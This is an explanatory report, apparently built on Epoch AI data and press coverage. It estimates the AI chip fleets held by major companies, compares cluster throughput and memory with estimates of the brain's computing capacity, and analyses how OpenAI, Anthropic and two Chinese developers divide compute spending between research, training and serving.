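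Epoch AI expected Anthropic to take about 600,000 of the TPUv7 chips in 2026, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than Oracle's whole fleet at the end of 2025. Outside investors may own many of the chips Anthropic ordered. Anthropic's own spending on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 was far too small to pay for so many. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, completed a first $35 billion of financing in June for Anthropic's deployment.

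### SpaceXAI, CoreWeave and China

SpaceXAI had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI based this figure on its estimates for the two Colossus sites, which hold nearly all the company's chips, rather than on chip sales. By late November 2026, the estimates for the same two sites had more than tripled, to about 1.75 million.

CoreWeave had about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (90% interval 811,000 to 866,000), more than SpaceXAI. The interval is narrow because CoreWeave publishes its power capacity every quarter and has disclosed chip counts. At the end of 2024 it had 250,000 chips and 360 MW of power. Smaller cloud companies probably own most of the remaining Nvidia chips, but Epoch AI knows of no complete breakdown. Tesla is one of the few other companies to have given a figure, which was 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025.

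Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total, or about 1 million H100-equivalents. This includes Huawei's chips and about 400,000 H100-equivalents that Nvidia legally sold to Chinese customers. It excludes chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 in violation of US export controls, which Epoch AI estimates at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Adding them would raise China's share to between 6.5% and 13%. The world total already includes the smuggled chips, because Nvidia recorded their sale to the first buyers.

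Trade statistics support the idea that smuggling was substantial. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a separate estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI computing sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. These shares describe where the chips are, not who owns them. American hyperscalers also have data centers abroad, and it is a coincidence that the 72% is close to their 71% share.

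### Growth in 2026

The amount of AI computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, or doubled about every nine months. In 2023, when the H100 went into mass production, it grew about sixfold. Some of the data suggest that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

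The total computing power of AI chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). About 12 million H100-equivalents had been sold by mid-2025, so the total a year later was about 31 million. More than a third of those 31 million were sold in the first half of 2026.

Venkat Somala and Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (2026), estimated that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter. The number of chips rose 65% from the second quarter, but their combined computing power doubled because a larger share were newer types. If total sales followed their trend, chip makers sold about 8 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, a quarter of them TPUs, and cumulative sales reached about 39 million by the end of September.

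The hyperscalers' share may have stopped rising. Nvidia said that in the quarter ending in January 2026 its sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to the hyperscalers, and Epoch AI cut its estimate of the five companies' share of Nvidia's data-center revenue to 53% for that quarter. Anthropic's TPU orders also suggest this.

### From sale to operation

Nvidia records a sale when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, according to Epoch AI. That customer often still has to build the chips into servers and ship them to the final owner.

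If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100-equivalents instead of 20 million. With a lag of two quarters, the number falls to about 12 million. With a one-quarter lag, about 31 million would be running at the end of September 2026.

Nobody has measured the average lag. CoreWeave's was probably among the shortest by late 2025, when Epoch AI assumed the company took about five weeks to put new chips into operation. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of CoreWeave's computing power was still waiting to be installed at the end of the year. The totals leave out chips that Nvidia had not yet sold. Its inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

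### Checks against the sites, and gaps

Comparisons with individual data centers mostly support the sales estimates. Oracle's estimated share of Nvidia's sales implies that it bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first nine months of 2025. Satellite evidence indicates that about 250,000 were at Abilene, its largest project at the time, by September. The Oracle total is plausible because the company has other customers, but many other totals would be plausible too. CoreWeave's disclosures allow a tighter check. They imply 1,472 watts of IT power per H100, close to the 1,454 watts given by the method Epoch AI uses for satellite estimates.

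Epoch AI's first published estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips was 2.5 million, 1.8 times the number that Amazon disclosed a month later. Epoch had estimated that two large Amazon sites had about 1 million of the chips at the end of 2025, then scaled up to the whole company by guessing what share of the chips those sites held. The site estimates were compatible with Amazon's figure, but the guess put too many chips elsewhere.

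Most of the world total has no such check. In November 2025, the 13 sites Epoch AI tracked held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide, according to its *Five AI Data Centers Will Hit 1 GW in 2026* (2025). Epoch AI's coverage was much better a year later, but still far from complete. The two methods also share some evidence, because site estimates often rely on the owner's chip purchases, and the estimate of SpaceXAI's holding comes from site data.

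Google's total is especially hard to verify because Google does not disclose how many TPUs it has, and Epoch AI has to estimate both the spending and the price. Epoch AI's central estimate for the price of a TPUv7 is $12,000. One research firm estimated $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money.

The count also leaves out Microsoft's Maia chips and Meta's MTIA chips, of which Meta has installed hundreds of thousands. Epoch AI says that both companies make far fewer chips than Google or Amazon, so the effect on the 2025 totals is probably small. The gap could grow if the count does not change. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports a forecast that shipments of custom AI chips will grow 45% in 2026, against 16% for the general-purpose AI chips that Nvidia and AMD sell. OpenAI's first chip began shipping in 2026, and Broadcom expects to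 start delivering one gigawatt of MTIA chips and networking equipment in the second half of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Epoch AI also does not subtract retired chips, which makes the count too high, but most of the chips are too new for this to matter much.

Ranking owners by 8-bit throughput also favors some chips over others. By Epoch AI's index of capacity to run AI agents, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, but its rated 8-bit throughput is only about 2.5 times as high. In mid-2026, Blackwell chips made up half of the world's 8-bit throughput and 73% of its capacity for agents, while Google's TPUv7 made up about 14% of the capacity for agents. Companies that rely on Blackwell would therefore rank higher by Epoch's index. However, in a test with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, GB300s achieved only about half the throughput the index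 predicted.

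## How far the systems exceed the brain estimates

The table divides the peak 8-bit throughput of several machines by four of Carlsmith's figures for the brain. These are 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, the two ends of his main range; 10^15, the reference figure; and 10^21, which he thought very unlikely to be too low.

| System | Peak at 8 bits, FLOP/s | ÷ 10^13 | ÷ 10^15 | ÷ 10^17 | ÷ 10^21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
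| One H100 | 2.0 × 10^15 | 200 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.000002 |
| Llama 3 cluster (16,384 H100s) | 3.2 × 10^19 | 3.2 million | 32,000 | 320 | 0.03 |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 2.2 × 10^21 | 220 million | 2.2 million | 22,000 | 2.2 |
| Colossus 2, late November 2026 | 2.9 × 10^21 | 290 million | 2.9 million | 29,000 | 2.9 |
| Google's fleet, end of 2025 | 1.0 × 10^22 | 1 billion | 10 million | 100,000 | 10 |
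| All AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 4.0 × 10^22 | 4 billion | 40 million | 400,000 | 40 |

The June figure for Colossus 2 has the best support, because it uses the chip counts in SpaceX's own filing. Dividing it by three of the brain figures gives:

2.2 × 10^21 ÷ 10^15 = 2.2 million

2.2 × 10^21 ÷ 10^17 = 22,000

2.2 × 10^21 ÷ 10^21 = 2.2

These ratios compare computing speeds, not numbers of brains. The first means that the peak speed of Colossus 2 is 2.2 million times Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s.

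Most of the uncertainty in this comparison comes from the brain estimates. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents for the Horinger site. That puts its peak between about 70,000 and 280,000 times 10^15 FLOP/s, a fourfold range, while the main range for the brain covers a factor of 10,000.

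### Sustained speed and precision

Carlsmith estimated how many operations a program would have to perform, so sustained throughput is a fairer comparison than peak. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a four-part series on the role of computing in AI, lists the use of peak figures first among the measure's shortcomings. Meta's Llama 3 cluster sustained 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is 6,500 times 10^15. That ratio is about a fifth of the one in the table.

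SpaceX has not published the utilisation of Colossus 2. At Llama 3's level, about 20% of the 8-bit peak, the site would have sustained 4.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s in June, and at 40% it would have sustained 8.8 × 10^20. Both are below Carlsmith's most extreme figure, 10^21. At its November size, the site would sustain 5.8 × 10^20 at 20% and slightly more than 10^21 at 40%. It is therefore doubtful whether the largest known site exceeds that figure on real work. Even at 20%, though, its June throughput would have been 4,400 times the top of Carlsmith's main range.

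A program that needed 16-bit numbers would halve the peak ratios. The 20% figure already allows for this, because Meta trained Llama 3 at 16 bits. A need for 64-bit numbers would change the result far more. Three-quarters of the chips at Colossus 2 in June were GB300s, which perform less than 2 teraFLOP/s each at 64 bits:

330,000 × 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s = 6.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s

This is only about seven times the top of the main range. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits are enough for a synapse, so a program that matched the brain's performance would probably not need such high precision, though a detailed physical simulation of the brain's cells might need it.

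### Memory and links between chips

Carlsmith also assumed that a computer would have enough memory, and fast enough connections, to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. But in chips that run language models, these circuits are often idle. To generate each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters and a stored record of the conversation from memory. It does little arithmetic with each number it reads, so memory speed often determines how fast the model produces output.

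Nvidia's H200, for example, has the same processor and peak FLOP/s as the H100, but more and faster memory. According to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, it runs a Llama model with 70 billion parameters up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100 does.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which measures capacity to run AI agents, to capture such differences. The index estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once if a model were working as an agent. Each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. Because each request stores so much context and adds so little new text to process, a chip can run short of memory long before it reaches the limit of its computing power.

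Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that, by this index, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, although its peak 8-bit throughput is only 2.5 times as high. Since the GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200, the H200 must have about three times the capacity of an H100, even though it has no more FLOP/s. Links between chips also affect capacity. Nexithon Technologies reports that each chip of the GB300's generation has about 1.9 times the capacity when linked in a group of 72 instead of a group of eight.

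The index leaves out how well software uses the hardware. If the GB300's real advantage over the H100 were half the index's figure, in line with the shortfall in the Kimi K3 test, it would still be five times the advantage in FLOP/s.

A FLOP/s comparison of two chips from the same company can therefore be off by a factor of five or ten on a common task. A chip and a brain are much less alike, for example in memory. If each of the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 to 1,000 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so matching the brain would take 1,250 to 12,500 H100s.

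| System | Peak throughput ÷ 10^15 FLOP/s | Fast memory ÷ brain's memory, at one byte per synapse |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 2 | 0.00008–0.0008 |
| Llama 3 cluster | 32,000 | 1.3–13 |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 2.2 million | at least 35–350 |

The range for Colossus 2 assumes its chips have only as much memory as an H100, but they have more. One byte per synapse is a guess, and servers also have slower memory that the table leaves out. Even so, Colossus 2 exceeds the brain by far less in memory than in arithmetic. An older Epoch AI study, reproduced on Longterm Wiki, found that chips' computing speed doubled about every 2.3 years, while their memory capacity and bandwidth doubled about every four. At those rates, speed grows about twentyfold in a decade and memory less than sixfold.

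### Many separate jobs

A site's throughput is the total for everything running there. The three companies that use Colossus 2 can each run thousands of jobs at once. A large training run applies tens of thousands of chips to one model, but a company serving customers divides the chips into small groups that each handle requests from many people.

This capacity is hard to concentrate on one request. In a November 2026 benchmark described by Nexithon Technologies, Vera Rubin NVL72, an Nvidia system with 72 chips, produced about 161 tokens per second for each of five simultaneous requests. With 1,536 requests, it produced about 32 tokens per second for each, but its total output was 61 times as high. With five requests, the system was therefore using only a small part of its capacity, and it could not use the rest to answer them 61 times faster.

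The arithmetic behind a single answer can be below brain scale. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. For the largest Llama 3 model at 100 tokens per second:

2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 100 ≈ 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s

That is about a twelfth of 10^15 FLOP/s, not counting the operations needed to read the user's prompt or the extra ones for long conversations. Newer models may also be much larger or smaller, since their developers rarely publish parameter counts. But a site rated at millions of times brain scale may be running a very large number of programs that each use less than 10^15 FLOP/s.

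### Running and learning

Throughput measures the arithmetic needed to run a program, whereas learning takes a total amount of arithmetic over time. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so a brain that did the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s for that long would perform:

10^15 FLOP/s × 9.5 × 10^8 s ≈ 10^24 FLOP

Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, took roughly 500 times as much. The result depends heavily on the brain estimate.

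| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | FLOP in 30 years | Llama 3 run ÷ 30 years | Grok 4 run ÷ 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 4,000 | 50,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 40 | 500 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 0.4 | 5 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 0.00004 | 0.0005 |

At 20% utilisation, Colossus 2 at its June size would perform 10^24 FLOP in less than 40 minutes. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would take about 32 years. If that estimate of the brain is right, and a program could learn as efficiently as a person, computing power would hardly limit its training.

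Current models learn much less efficiently than people, at least from text. Someone who heard or read 50,000 words a day for 30 years would take in about 550 million words. Llama 3 trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which is more than 20,000 times as much text, even allowing for tokens that are only parts of words.

The comparison favors the brain in one respect, because the 10^24 FLOP exclude the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain's structure. A language model usually starts with random parameters. The word count also leaves out what people learn from sight, sound and touch. Training has a different advantage for the company that pays for it, because one run can produce a model that answers millions of users, while every person has to learn separately.

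### The hardware overhang argument

Some people conclude from these ratios that computers are already fast enough for human-level AI and lack only the software. Moravec made a conditional claim of this kind in 1998, when he predicted that cheap machines of the 2020s would have enough power and memory to match the brain if given suitable programs. Carlsmith's claim has the same condition, and he did not estimate when anyone would write such a program.

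A "hardware overhang" exists when computers could already run human-level AI, but nobody yet knows how to program it. A developer who then found the software could run many copies at once without waiting for new machines. At its June size and 20% utilisation, Colossus 2 could have run about 440,000 copies of a program that needed 10^15 FLOP/s, or 4,400 copies of one that needed 10^17 FLOP/s. It could not have run a program that needed 10^21 FLOP/s.

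If new chips took three months to install, about 31 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of September 2026. At 20% utilisation, they could run about 12 million copies of a system that needs 10^15 FLOP/s. The world has about eight billion people, so by this measure AI chips still have far less total throughput than human brains.

Memory could reduce the number of copies further. Copies of one model can share a single set of parameters, as they do when a company serves many customers. If each copy had to learn separately, as people do, it would need its own parameters. At one byte per synapse, the memory of Colossus 2 might then hold only a few hundred copies.

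The best evidence for an overhang is how quickly software reduces the computing needed for a given ability. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Better chips explain only a small part of the decline. A GB300 costs about 1.7 times as much as an H100, so even with 25 times the capacity it does about 15 times as much work per dollar, a gain of about 2.5-fold a year over the three years between the two chips. Lower profit margins may account for some of the rest, but much of it must come from smaller models and better software.

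New methods can also raise the best performance available. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that scores on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities have risen faster since late 2024, when developers began to release "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Reasoning is a change in software, although it also uses more computing for each answer.

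Finding new software also takes hardware, which weakens the overhang argument. Developers test ideas by training models, so a shortage of chips limits how many ideas they can test. Moravec argued that AI tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. Falling costs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they apply to things that models can already do. The first model to reach a level of performance often needs far more computing than later models that match it, so there can be plenty of hardware for existing abilities but too little to develop new ones.

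AI companies act as if they need more computing power. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues attribute the construction boom to a belief that more data and computing power make AI more capable. The spending does not prove that research needs more computing power, since companies would buy chips to serve their customers even if research needed no more.

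### Does the ratio predict ability?

Others object that the ratio of two FLOP/s figures is a poor measure of what a machine can do. The brain keeps its memories in the same synapses that process its signals, while a chip has to move data between its memory and its arithmetic circuits. Today's models also need far more text than people do. A large surplus of one resource does not necessarily make up for a shortage of another. For example, researchers have failed to simulate the roundworm despite having ample computing power.

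Even among AI developers, raw throughput is a poor guide to a model's ability. In June 2026, Colossus 2 had more than eight times the computing power of the largest Chinese site that Epoch AI had found. The record for computing power at a single site takes almost two years to grow that much. Yet GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, by Epoch AI's measure. The comparison is loose because cybersecurity is only one field, Z.ai may have used chips elsewhere, and no developer is known to have used a whole site of Colossus 2's size for one training run.

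These objections are convincing reasons not to treat 2.2 million as a measure of intelligence. They are weaker against the narrower claim that arithmetic speed is no longer the main obstacle to running a program as capable as a person. If the brain needs 10^17 FLOP/s or less, Colossus 2 has thousands of times the necessary speed, and it would still have enough even if the comparison were wrong by a large factor.

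The abilities of current models also support the narrower claim. Carlsmith's standard is performance on tasks, and AI now does some tasks that almost no person can. In May 2026, an AI system solved a mathematical problem that had stumped experts for 80 years, according to Satariano and colleagues. However, success at one task does not show how much computing the full range of human tasks would take, and a system can use many copies of a model, or a lot of time, to solve a single problem. A better test would record the FLOP that a model and its tools used on tasks with a known human completion time, then divide by that time. If models could do most human work within 10^15 FLOP/s, that would directly support Carlsmith's figure without relying on synapse counts.

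## How AI developers divide computing between research, training and serving

Financial records are the best public evidence of how AI developers use their computing. When a developer rents chips, the rent appears in its accounts, which separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of research and development (R&D). Journalists have obtained several of OpenAI's figures. Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, have published theirs in the documents companies file before selling shares to the public.

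In each case below, research took about half or more of the computing budget. Research here includes final training runs, which take up much less of that budget than the work that precedes them.

| Developer and period | Research compute | Serving | Serving's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | over $8 billion | about 50%, possibly less |
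| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $2.4 billion, plus free users | at most 27%, or 34% with free users |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

Epoch AI took the MiniMax and Z.ai figures from the companies' prospectuses. Its figures for Anthropic in 2025 rest on press reports of the company's projections that December, and it calls them somewhat speculative. The reports put spending on model training at $4.1 billion, revenue at $4.5 billion and gross margin at 40%. That margin implies that serving cost the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion.

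### OpenAI's spending in 2024

OpenAI owned hardly any AI chips in 2024, so it paid cloud companies for nearly all its computing. Epoch AI reconstructed these payments from documents that OpenAI shared with investors that September, as reported by The Information and The New York Times. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over multiple years.

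The $1 billion for research is amortized, meaning spread over several years' accounts, so OpenAI spent more than that. Epoch AI assumed a period of two years, which makes the actual spending $2 billion. It added the $3 billion for training because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes training from research. Epoch AI estimates that about $480 million of the resulting $5 billion went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released.

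The two-year assumption affects the total but not the main conclusion. If OpenAI spread the cost over four years, research compute was $7 billion and final runs took 7% of it. If the $1 billion was the whole cost, research compute was $4 billion and final runs took 12%.

The investor documents also relied on projections for the last three months of 2024. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 show $7.81 billion in R&D expenses and $2.65 billion in cost of revenue, the direct cost of providing its products. Both figures include costs other than computing, such as staff, so they are compatible with Epoch AI's estimates but do not confirm them.

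### The cost of a final training run

OpenAI has not said what any of these runs cost. For GPT-4.5, probably the most expensive, Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the number of operations, so it multiplied the number of chips by the time and the rental price:

cost = chips × days × 24 × price per chip-hour

| Input | Low (10th percentile) | High (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
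| H100s in the cluster | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Length of the run, days | 90 | 165 |
| Price per H100-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

The chip count comes from satellite images and an outside estimate of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. At the middle values of 60,000 chips, 120 days and $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $350 million, most of the $480 million total. Using the low value for all three inputs gives $130 million, and using the high values gives $1.2 billion, though all three inputs are unlikely to have been so far off in the same direction.

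For OpenAI's other models, Epoch AI estimated the FLOP and converted them to dollars. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give the formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The expression in brackets is the number of operations a chip completes in an hour, since an hour has 3,600 seconds. For a run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour:

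10^25 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.25 × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $22 million

Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for most training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00. Within those ranges, the same run could cost $12 million to $56 million.

The FLOP estimates are also uncertain, because OpenAI publishes few details of its training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. For Sora Turbo, a video generator, its high estimate is 100 times its low one. Epoch AI also assumed that turning an existing model into one of OpenAI's early reasoning models took between 1% and 30% of the computing used to train the original.

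Estimating the cost of Meta's Llama 3 run takes less guesswork because Meta published its chips' sustained speed. At 400 teraFLOP/s per chip, the run's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP works out to about 26 million chip-hours. Renting the chips at $2 an hour would have cost about $53 million, though Meta used its own.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their prospectuses disclose research compute but not the cost of final training runs, so Denain and Wu estimated that cost with the formula above.

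| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final runs' share | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

Developers pay for a model's training months before they release it, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period to the models released over a period starting one quarter later.

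MiniMax's share depends heavily on the video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that its final training run cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6% to 24%. This figure is probably too low, because the calculation removes the Hailuo runs but leaves the research on Hailuo in the total.

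The figures for MiniMax's total also conflict. Denain and Wu give $141 million for twelve months, while Epoch AI's other analysis gives $142 million for the last nine of those months. If the nine-month figure is right, MiniMax spent more than $141 million over the full year, and the final runs' share was below 22.6%. Z.ai's share may also be too high, because its disclosed figure covers computing services bought from other companies but not the equipment it owns.

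Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the developer's software rewards the successful attempts, adds another uncertainty. Chips achieve much lower utilisation on it than on ordinary training. Denain and Wu give a range of 5% to 20% in the body of their article but 1% to 10% in the appendix. At the lower range, the same reinforcement learning would cost two to five times as much.

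Even with these problems, final training runs accounted for less than half of research spending at all three companies. Denain and Wu considered whether companies that follow the leaders spend less on experiments. A follower can read published research, train on the output of a better model, or learn from a competitor's success that an approach works. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. Z.ai's share does not fit, because it is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question, especially when a single video model can account for most of the difference.

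### OpenAI in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's spending on cloud computing rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. The 2025 spending was split roughly evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) likewise puts inference spending at more than $8 billion, with about $4.5 billion for paying users and about $4 billion for free users.

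The audited accounts suggest that research took more than half. Zitron reports what OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main cloud provider, in 2025:

| Category in OpenAI's accounts | Paid to Microsoft |
|---|---|
| Research and development | $10.59 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $6.05 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.53 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.04 billion |

If these payments were all for computing, 62% went to research. How OpenAI accounts for free users could explain some of the difference from an even split. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that in the first half of 2025 OpenAI counted the cost of serving free users as marketing, since free access is the main way it attracts customers. OpenAI's sales and marketing expenses rose from $1.11 billion in 2024 to $5.73 billion in 2025. But only $0.53 billion of the 2025 amount went to Microsoft, and even if all of that paid for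 serving free users, serving would be just 38% of the payments.

The Microsoft figures are also an imperfect measure of computing. They add up to $17.2 billion, more than the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing with all its suppliers. The total may include the 20% or so of its revenue, about $2.6 billion, that OpenAI also gave Microsoft. If that payment is part of the cost of revenue, Microsoft received even less for serving. But OpenAI may have used other suppliers' chips mostly for serving. A research share of between half and two-thirds is consistent with most of this evidence.

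OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. No comparable figure exists for how it is dividing that money between research, training and serving. The company has filed confidentially for a share offering, so its prospectus is not public.

### Anthropic's S-1

Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, 2026. The table shows its figures for the first half of the year, as reported by Tom's Hardware in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

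| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | Disclosed |
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Disclosed |
| Cost of revenue | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Disclosed |
| Free access to Claude | at most $0.12 billion | at most $0.64 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $1.20 billion | at least $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate |

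Serving paying customers accounts for at most 27% of computing spending in 2026, compared with at most 44% a year earlier. These figures are the cost of revenue divided by total computing spending, and they are maximums because cost of revenue can include other expenses. Tom's Hardware subtracted the cost of revenue and its estimate for free access from the total, which leaves at least 66% for training, research and internal use.

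Serving grew more slowly than the rest of Anthropic's computing even though revenue rose fourteenfold. The company's cost of revenue fell from 88 cents per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 15 cents in early 2026. Cheaper, more efficient serving and a shortage of chips probably each explain part of this drop. Anthropic wrote that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute".

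The shortage makes the 66% more informative about Anthropic's priorities. Anthropic treats its computing as one shared resource, so it could presumably have moved some chips from research to customers willing to pay for them. It evidently considered the research on those chips more valuable than serving more customers.

Anthropic's S-1 does not give separate figures for training, research and internal use, or the cost of any final training run. It lists the four kinds of chip the company uses, but not the share of each or the total power. Some other figures, including third-quarter revenue and total spending commitments, were blank in October because Anthropic had not yet completed them.

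Anthropic's November 2 amendment to its S-1 reported spending on compute and infrastructure of $9.86 billion in the third quarter and $18.81 billion over nine months, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion. Commitments came to about $895 billion, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that almost all of this is for computing and infrastructure. Neither account gives the third quarter's cost of revenue, which would show whether the share spent on serving had changed.

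Anthropic's computing bill was $433 million in 2023 and has since grown about fourfold a year, while OpenAI's has grown threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

### Where research and serving overlap

Some of the work that developers record as a research cost, such as producing artificial training data, is technically inference, because a finished or partly trained model is producing text. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model may write thousands of programs for the developer's software to test. The chips do much the same work as when the model responds to a customer.

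Post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, has grown quickly. It follows pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers typically used 100 times as much computing for pre-training as for post-training until about 2024. New methods for training reasoning models then made extra post-training so effective that a developer could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training.

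In an illustrative example from Epoch AI, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training under the old methods needs only $20 million of pre-training under the new ones, with the same post-training cost. The reduction in pre-training is roughly tenfold and depends on the benchmark used.

Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5's final training run probably used less computing than GPT-4.5's, though GPT-5 was the newer and better model. OpenAI's spending on research computing was still growing, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Learning to use the new methods took many experiments, so the size of OpenAI's final runs was a misleading measure of how much research it was doing.

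Synthetic training data also makes a model's training compute hard to define. If a large model writes the text used to train a smaller one, the smaller model's total could include only its own training run, or also the compute used to write the text, or even a share of the compute used to train the large model. This choice can change the final run's share of research spending even though the computation performed is the same.

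Computing that developers use internally is also hard to classify. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Financial Express. When Claude fixes a bug for a customer, the computing adds to Anthropic's cost of revenue, but the same work for an Anthropic programmer adds to operating expenses. Tom's Hardware's estimate groups that internal computing with training and research. The S-1 doesn't show how much of the $5.93 billion went to internal use.

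In a larger example of internal use described by Sacra, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched biological datasets for 21 hours, using 210 million tokens, and helped identify an enzyme system whose function is still under investigation. If Claude had as many parameters as the largest Llama 3 model, processing those tokens would take about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which Meta's Llama 3 cluster could have done in under half a minute. A developer can therefore do a lot of such work with a small share of its research computing budget.

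Anthropic's computing total includes chips that cloud companies use to host its models, while OpenAI's total excludes such chips, which also affects the comparison. Epoch AI's high estimate puts the chips Microsoft uses to host OpenAI's models at 25% of OpenAI's own computing. If OpenAI split its own computing evenly between serving and everything else in 2025, including Microsoft's chips would raise serving's share from 50% to 60%. Epoch AI estimates that chips cloud companies used to host Anthropic's models made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total that year.

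### From dollars to FLOP

An activity's share of spending can differ a good deal from its share of arithmetic. Denain and Wu point out that experiments usually have lower utilisation than final runs, because chips sit idle while researchers fix errors or prepare the next test. If the rest of OpenAI's research ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would have accounted for 9.6% of research spending in 2024 but about 18% of the FLOP.

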